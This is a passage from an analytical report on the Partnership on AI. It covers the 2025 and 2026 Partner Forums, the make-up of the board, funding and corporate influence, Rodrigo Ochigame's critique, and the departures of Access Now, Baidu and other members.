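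Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya of PAI gave a short talk that day on documenting what AI systems do after release, which may have been a better guide to PAI's later work. In 2026 they wrote a progress report on 13 providers of foundation models. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), they reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how much the providers had improved at practices such as sharing usage information, supporting research on social effects and reporting incidents. Their review is close to the tracking of members' practices that Finlay promised in 2021, although it covers only what providers make public.

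### San Francisco, October 2025

PAI held the 2025 Forum at Salesforce Tower on 21 October. PAI's *Building Trust and Defining the Future at PAI's 2025 Partner Forum* (2025) lists four themes: trust, futures, international perspectives and agents. It describes talks on every theme except international perspectives.

#### Trust and work

PAI argued that the public was losing trust in AI and that organisations were starting to feel the effects. It cited an MIT report in which 95% of companies investing in AI pilots saw no return. This figure doesn't show much about trust, because a pilot can also fail if the software is poor or nobody fits it into the way staff work.

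David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, defined trust more carefully, as handing over something that matters to you and expecting the recipient to look after it as you would. By this definition, a system could do exactly what its owner designed it to do and still not deserve the trust of a user whose interests differ from the owner's. Turner Lee, back for a second year, said that trust begins when people know the technology will not harm them, and that they are more confident when the data represents them.

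In a discussion about work with Michael George of PAI, Aiha Nguyen of Data & Society wanted people to define "the new work" that AI creates, and to ask about the quality of jobs as well as their number. In another conversation, Lilian Coral of the think tank New America suggested that AI could let nonprofits spend less time on symptoms and more on the underlying failures in housing, healthcare and education. Kip Wainscott of JPMorganChase said businesses would have to adapt in their own way.

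#### Detecting agents' failures in real time

The agents panel started from a PAI report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. Real-time detection means monitoring an agent while it works, so that a person or another program can step in before a mistake causes harm. This matters more for agents than for chatbots because a person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may have already sent an email or moved money by the time anyone reviews its work.

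PAI describes the report as a framework for deciding when this kind of live monitoring should be a priority. Watching every step costs money and can slow an agent down. This monitoring is easier to justify for an agent that makes payments than for one that sorts a reading list.

A separate PAI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, finds that current software frameworks for building agents do not consistently produce the records businesses need to monitor those agents. A company could therefore decide that an agent needs close supervision but lack the information to supervise it.

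#### Song and Ball on safeguards

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, took different approaches to regulation. Song argued that safeguards would help adoption and innovation, not slow them down as people usually worry. A business may be reluctant to give an agent access to its accounts if nothing limits what the agent can do.

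Ball expected governance to evolve alongside AI systems and thought the systems might even develop some of it themselves. Ball saw the government's job as setting the right incentives and making sure people are held accountable.

The two positions are mostly compatible, although PAI presented them as a debate about balancing innovation with governance. Song argued that safeguards are useful, and Ball discussed where they should come from. If Song is right that safeguards help to sell agents, companies already have a reason to build them, which supports Ball's preference for incentives over detailed rules. The difficulty is with harms to outsiders. Customers will pay for protection against an agent that loses their money, but not necessarily to protect a stranger whom the agent harasses or defrauds. Ball's answer is accountability, which requires records good enough to establish afterwards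 what the agent did.

Paula Goldman of Salesforce said the aim should be to find the right pattern of interaction between people and agents. PAI did not report any replies between Song and Ball.

### Geneva, July 2026

The 2026 Forum was held in a Geneva hotel on 6 July, the day the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in the city. Secretary-General António Guterres said that the Dialogue gave every country a seat at the table for the first time, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Finlay co-led the Dialogue's session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The location let PAI reach officials who were already in town, though PAI admitted afterwards that expensive cities keep some groups away from such gatherings.

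The first panel was called "Who decides, who benefits, who pays". The advertised speakers included Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body), Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Alexandra Walden of Google.

#### What speakers said about AI's effects

PAI published several figures from the evening:

- One organisation said that it had supported more than 17 million conversations, with an AI system handing people over to trained volunteers under the supervision of mental-health professionals. Many users were under 18. This was probably Crisis Text Line, whose chief impact officer was on the programme.
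- PAI reported that AI assistance had raised productivity in call centres by 14–15% without a matching rise in wages. It named neither a speaker nor a study.
- PAI attributed to the consultancy PwC an estimate that assistive AI had generated up to $330 billion in "socioeconomic value" for households, by helping with childcare, eldercare and daily organisation.

The last two figures are not comparable because the call-centre figure measures output at work, while a household estimate has to put a price on things like time saved at home. PAI did not explain how PwC did this.

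Speakers were generally more interested in using existing rules than in writing new ones. One example was the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which predate generative AI and set out duties for governments and responsibilities for companies. Their weak point is remedy, because many companies have not formally committed to them and enforcement is inconsistent even among those that have. One speaker thought that American consumer-protection law might already cover payments by AI agents, and that the harder job was building the technical systems to apply it.

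There were also examples of workers with some influence. A writers' guild had negotiated protections against AI, and a committee in the European banking sector reviews job cuts linked to AI before they take effect. PAI added that it had found in its own scenario planning that people in countries where growth has stalled tend to see AI as a chance to restart it, while those in more established labour markets mostly see a risk.

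#### The Global AI Progress Hub and its companion report

PAI used the Forum to announce two projects, the Global AI Progress Hub and the report *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*. In the invitation, PAI had called the hub the "Responsible AI Action Registry" and the report the "Global AI Progress Report".

The Hub is a public tracker where organisations will record their actions, progress and outcomes. A hypothetical bank might record that it had started testing its lending software for bias, then how many systems it had tested, and later whether fewer customers had received unfair decisions. PAI (2026) named BBC StoryWorks and a New America series on AI for "middle powers" among the early contributors. PAI will start with its members and plans to add other organisations and commitments from international summits later.

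The annual report assesses whether the actions in the Hub are producing real-world results. A working group of PAI members and outsiders will guide its method and editorial direction. Each edition will build on the previous one so readers can follow changes over several years.

Finlay said that the field has plenty of principles but lacks "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice. Verification will be the hard part, because organisations will supply the Hub's entries themselves and have a reason to report successes, and PAI has not explained how anyone will check them. PAI calls the report independent, but it leads both projects, and some of its members are helping to fund them. The report could still be useful if it named organisations that had not kept their promises, but PAI has not said whether it will.

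Neither project appears to have launched. PAI expects to open the Hub to the public in spring 2027 and has given no date for the first report. PAI's announcements up to 8 October 2026 do not mention a launch, and in early November the Hub was not among the resources on its home page. Meanwhile, PAI has moved ahead with another subject from Geneva, AI's effects on people's relationships and mental health. On 8 October it announced a new area of work on psychological well-being and eight new members in that field.

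### From working sessions to panels

The Forums have lost most of the time in which members once worked on documents together. These figures exclude meals, breaks and receptions:

| Forum | Venue | Panels and talks | Working sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | LinkedIn's San Francisco office | 5 hours | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| December 2024 | Museum of Pop Culture, Seattle | 4 hours 40 minutes | None |
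| October 2025 | Salesforce Tower, San Francisco | Most of a day running from 9 to 5 | None that PAI described |
| July 2026 | Hotel in Geneva | Just under 2 hours | None |

In 2023, working sessions took up about a third of this time, though each invitee could help with only one project. LinkedIn provided the space and catering that year.

PAI filled the Seattle day with three panels, three short talks and two keynote slots. This format lets more members hear about each subject but gives them less chance to change anything. This was clearest in Geneva, where PAI had invited members to help shape the two new projects, but the most obvious place to do so was a 35-minute panel called "Collective Impact Made Visible", followed later by conversation over drinks. Detailed work now seems to happen at separate events, such as a workshop on AI and human connection that PAI held in 2026.

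## How much do the companies steer PAI, and why did members leave?

Now that the Forums have few or no working sessions, PAI's staff, directors and donors probably have more say over its work than the members who attend. Companies do not formally control the board, but until 2026 its chair always came from a founding company, and in 2024 companies supplied four-fifths of PAI's money.

### The board

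When Heer described PAI in 2018, the board had six seats for the founding companies (Google and DeepMind shared one) and six for other organizations: the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the MacArthur Foundation, OpenAI, Arizona State University, Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley. Heer counted OpenAI as a nonprofit, which it was at the time, but it also competed with DeepMind to build AI. Both founding co-chairs, Horvitz of Microsoft and Suleyman of DeepMind, came from companies.

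The nonprofit side of the board may have been short of directors in 2018. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a page of data from PAI's tax returns, lists all six outside directors for 2017 but only three for 2018, from the ACLU, the MacArthur Foundation and Harvard, alongside six from companies. The data could be incomplete, though, since it lists Carol Rose of the ACLU for 2018 and 2020 but not for 2019.

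PAI changed its bylaws in July 2022. In *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*, it said the board would grow to 18 within three years, guaranteed a balance between companies and public-benefit organisations, and opened the company seats to firms other than the founders. Six directors joined that October, including two from Meta and DeepMind, and PAI appointed another six in 2024 to complete the expansion.

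PAI's *Our Team* page has a roster from after the expansion but before the latest changes. By affiliation, the 18 directors split evenly:

- Nine came from Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- The other nine came from the ACLU, the Ford Foundation, the Brookings Institution, the BBC, a philanthropic group called AI Collaborative, a disarmament centre in Vienna and three universities.

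So every founding company still had a seat. The seats are split evenly only if OpenAI now counts as a company. If OpenAI is a nonprofit, as Heer classified it, the nonprofit side would have ten seats and the companies eight.

Three more directors joined in August 2025 as others' terms ended, according to PAI. One was Christina Colclough, the union official from the 2019 panel on worker wellbeing. In early 2026 Jatin Aythora of the BBC replaced Apple's Jerremy Holland as chair, and Nicol Turner Lee and Premkumar Natarajan became vice-chairs. Natarajan, of Capital One, had previously sat on the board for Amazon.

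According to PAI's *Transparency and Governance* page, directors approve the overall research strategy and every membership application, but they cannot dictate a project's findings, even those that would hurt a founding company's profits. This is PAI's main argument about the board, and it describes a real limit. The limit does not cover the choice of subjects, however, and outsiders would find it hard to notice a subject that PAI never took up. In October 2020 Terah Lyons told the technology news site VentureBeat (2020) that PAI had done no research on AI's role in concentrating power in technology companies. Nothing suggests that the board blocked such research, and PAI's work on shared prosperity came fairly close to the subject, but one would still expect this kind of gap if companies influenced the agenda.

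### The money

The founding companies started PAI with grants lasting several years. ProPublica's figures show a large early surplus, which PAI then spent:

| Year | Revenue | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $7.5 million | +$6.6 million |
| 2018 | $10.2 million | +$7.3 million |
| 2019 | $6.1 million | −$1.1 million |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | −$0.8 million |
| 2021 | $6.0 million | −$2.5 million |
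| 2022 | $6.6 million | −$1.4 million |
| 2023 | $6.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| 2024 | $9.0 million | +$0.7 million |

After five deficits in a row, PAI's net assets had fallen from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. This probably made it more dependent on donors renewing their gifts.

PAI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 80% of revenue as corporate and 14% as philanthropic. Applied to the revenue on PAI's tax return, those shares come to about $7.2 million from companies and $1.3 million from foundations. In 2025, the split was 53% corporate and 47% philanthropic, according to that year's annual report. PAI gave only percentages for 2025, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from foundations giving more and how much from companies giving less. In May, PAI (2026) announced more philanthropic funding, a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations.

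Each member company makes an annual contribution. PAI does not state the amount on its governance page, but a rough estimate for 2024 is an average of $350,000 per company, based on the about 20 companies in its member list for that year. The typical company may well have paid much less, because the average includes whatever the founders gave.

PAI argues that the form of these gifts protects its independence. It treats "primary corporate funding" as general support, which the donor cannot earmark for a project or exchange for a service. A company therefore cannot pay for a study of its own product and expect a favorable result. By this standard, foundations have more direct influence than companies. *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021) distinguishes unearmarked corporate gifts from the support of funders who work with PAI on specific projects with "explicit outputs and outcomes". Foundations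 have also had board seats. The MacArthur Foundation's Eric Sears was vice-chair of PAI's board in 2022, when the foundation awarded PAI $750,000 over three years.

I think the argument is right about individual projects and much weaker about the organisation as a whole.

Donors who cannot decide how a gift is spent can still choose not to give again, and PAI would have struggled to replace $7.2 million in 2024. The word "primary" also allows exceptions. Microsoft's founding gift to the SAIGE Fund, for example, was meant for PAI's council of safety advisers, which PAI described at its launch as supporting the organisation's "Excellence and Independence".

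### Ochigame's charge and the criminal-justice report

Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made the broadest accusation against PAI in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. In Ochigame's account, companies could accept voluntary principles or mild laws requiring technical fixes, but not laws that banned a profitable product, and academics who worked on ethics with the companies helped make the milder options look sufficient.

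Much of the article is about the Media Lab and its director, Joichi Ito, who had resigned over financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The part about PAI concerns a California bill, S.B. 10, which would end cash bail and expand the use of software that scores defendants' risk before trial. In November 2018 PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement on the bill to the state's Judicial Council, writing that there was "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame considered this an attempt to influence the law, whether or not it met the legal definition of lobbying.

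Ochigame and three colleagues objected that December. Their own research had led them to oppose the tools outright, and they thought PAI's draft treated the problem as a technical one that better data could solve. One colleague wrote in an internal email that "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI", though the ACLU had a board seat at the time. The group urged Ito to take the Media Lab out of PAI, but the lab stayed and was still on PAI's member list for 2025.

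Ito made the accusation about watered-down statements in a private message to David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma. Ito complained that civil society was poorly represented in industry groups and wrote of PAI that "they water down stuff we try to say" against risk scores. Ito did not name a company or identify a sentence that anyone had changed. The message is good evidence that a senior figure at a member organisation was frustrated with PAI, but weak evidence that companies edited the statement.

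PAI published its finished report in April 2019, eight months before Ochigame's article. According to *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), PAI's announcement, the report has ten requirements that jurisdictions had largely failed to meet. They cover matters such as biased data, user training, and checks on tools already in use. PAI recommended that policymakers either avoid the tools "altogether" in decisions to jail people or find ways to meet the requirements through future standards. It said an overwhelming majority of the experts it consulted thought the existing tools were not ready.

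This is much tougher than Ochigame's account suggests. Ochigame described the final statement as focused on requirements for responsible deployment, and used the phrase "meek concession" for an added line saying that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. The article does not mention the advice to avoid the tools altogether. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit member that works on technology and justice, said Upturn knew of no American jurisdiction close to meeting all ten requirements. In practice, PAI was advising all of them not to use the tools yet.

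Ochigame's objection to the framing still holds, however, because PAI's second option assumes that a tool could become acceptable if it met the right standards. The campaigners Ochigame supported rejected that assumption because the tools learn from arrest and conviction records that reflect racial disparities in policing. About 30 to 40 members contributed to the report, and PAI warned that it did not represent any single member's view.

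Ochigame also pointed out that none of the major companies in PAI sold pretrial risk tools. If so, the report is a weak test of corporate influence, since a harsh conclusion would have done them little harm. Facial recognition would be a better test, because Amazon and Microsoft did sell it. PAI published an educational resource on facial recognition but took no position.

*Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), a scholarly collection on AI ethics, reprinted the essay, but the reprint adds no new evidence about PAI.

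### Access Now

The digital-rights group Access Now gave three reasons for resigning, one of which was facial recognition. It published its resignation letter on 13 October 2020, four days after that year's online All Partners Meeting ended. The letter does not mention the meeting, and there is no evidence that anything said there prompted it. Access Now had been a member for about a year, and wrote that it had learned from conversations with other members.

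Access Now's first reason for leaving was that there was "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play within PAI". The complaint must have been about influence rather than numbers, because VentureBeat reported that over half of the 100-plus members were nonprofit, civic or human-rights groups, and PAI's own figures for 2021 include 53 nonprofits among 95 members. But Access Now gave no examples of decisions from which PAI had excluded civil society.

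Access Now also wrote that it had not seen PAI change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. This is the most serious of the three, because Access Now had joined to change companies' behaviour. But it had been a member for only a year, and it would not have been able to see some changes inside companies.

The last complaint was that members disagreed too much for PAI to produce anything useful to Access Now. The group wanted human-rights assessments, red lines, and a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and it recognised that PAI's publications could not match those positions. This complaint is about the limits of consensus more than corporate control. An organisation that includes both companies selling a technology and people who want to ban it will probably not call for a ban, even if everyone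 behaves honestly.

Lyons replied that changing an industry takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. On facial recognition, she said that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most effect, and was not always in the best position to take a stance. She also said that companies had already made some incremental changes, and gave two examples:

- Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in the deepfake detection challenge that PAI oversaw. This shows that they cooperated on a shared problem, but better detection was useful to them anyway, and joining a competition does not require a company to change its products or consult anyone.
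- PAI's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced how companies dealt with those problems internally. Lyons declined to name the companies, so outsiders could not check this.

Neither example addresses the complaint about consulting civil society. Amazon and Microsoft had made a much larger change that June by pausing sales of facial recognition to American police, but they did so during mass protests, and VentureBeat did not report Lyons claiming credit for it.

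PAI later developed a somewhat better way to show what companies were doing. It required supporters of its synthetic media framework to write case studies on how they had applied it, and published 16 in 2024, including ones from Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Although the companies described their own work, the case studies identified them by name.

### Baidu

The Chinese technology company Baidu joined PAI in October 2018 and had left by June 2020. Baidu reportedly cited the cost of membership, while reporters stressed the growing tension between the United States and China.

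Cost alone is not a very convincing reason for Baidu to leave. Even if its contribution was close to the rough 2024 average of $350,000, that was a small sum for a company of its size. But cost and tension with the United States are compatible explanations, since the tension could have made Baidu think it was no longer worth paying to belong to an American-based organisation alongside its American competitors.

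However, many companies with no connection to China have also disappeared from PAI's membership, so Baidu might have left anyway. PAI still listed China among its members' countries in 2021, so it had not lost all its Chinese members. But it had no large Chinese AI developer then, and its 2025 list did not include one either.

### Other departures

PAI announces new members but rarely draws attention to those that leave. Its totals have mostly gone up:

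| Date | Members |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | 53 |
| September 2019 | 100 |
| 2021 | 95 |
| 2023 | 119 |
| 2024 | 128 |
| 2025 | 141 names on PAI's list |
| 2026 | Over 150 |

Membership rose by nine between 2023 and 2024, but 17 organisations joined in 2024, so about eight must have left. Apparently no members left the following year, since PAI reported 13 new members for 2025, which matches the rise from 128 to 141, and every name on the 2024 list is also on the 2025 list. PAI announced five more members in April 2026 and eight in October, which would bring the total to 154 if nobody left.

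Comparing membership lists gives a better idea of who left. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) lists the members as of May 2017. Of the eight companies on it that were not founders, only Intel and Sony are on PAI's 2025 list, while eBay, McKinsey, Salesforce, SAP, Zalando and Cogitai are missing. The four companies that joined in October 2017 are also missing, but 14 of the 17 nonprofits from May 2017 remain.

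This complicates the idea that companies run PAI for their own benefit. The founders have stayed, but ten of the first twelve companies to join them have left, apparently because they decided membership was not worth keeping or no longer existed in a form that could keep it. Companies also have to pay, which may explain much of the difference.

The missing nonprofits are the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, which joined in October 2017, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. VentureBeat described the three rights groups as members when Access Now resigned, so they seem to have left later. None appears to have explained publicly why it left. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Amnesty had supported bans on facial recognition, as Access Now did, but so had the ACLU, which remains a member and has a director on PAI's board.

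An organization missing from PAI's member list has not necessarily quarreled with PAI, or even left. The 2024 list has only about 118 names for 128 members, and it leaves out Meedan and the Future of Life Institute, which are both on the 2025 list. Salesforce is on neither list, yet it hosted the 2025 Forum, and Salesforce's Paula Goldman praised PAI's Enterprise AI Steering Committee in that year's annual report.

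### Who can afford to take part

After the Geneva Forum, PAI admitted in *Responsible AI Takes Shape* that AI governance gatherings, including its own, can be too expensive to attend for civil society and for participants from the Global South (the poorer countries mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America). This gives some support to Access Now's complaint about civil society's role, although that complaint concerned influence within PAI, not travel costs.

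The membership has long had a similar imbalance. In 2021, 68 of the 95 members were in North America, one was in Africa and none was in Latin America. The 2025 list includes Data Privacy Brazil and Code for Africa, but membership does not cover the cost of travel and lodging for meetings in San Francisco or Geneva. PAI has sometimes consulted people in these regions separately. In spring 2021, it and WITNESS held two meetings with journalists, activists and researchers in Africa and South America to ask who should have access to tools for detecting deepfakes.
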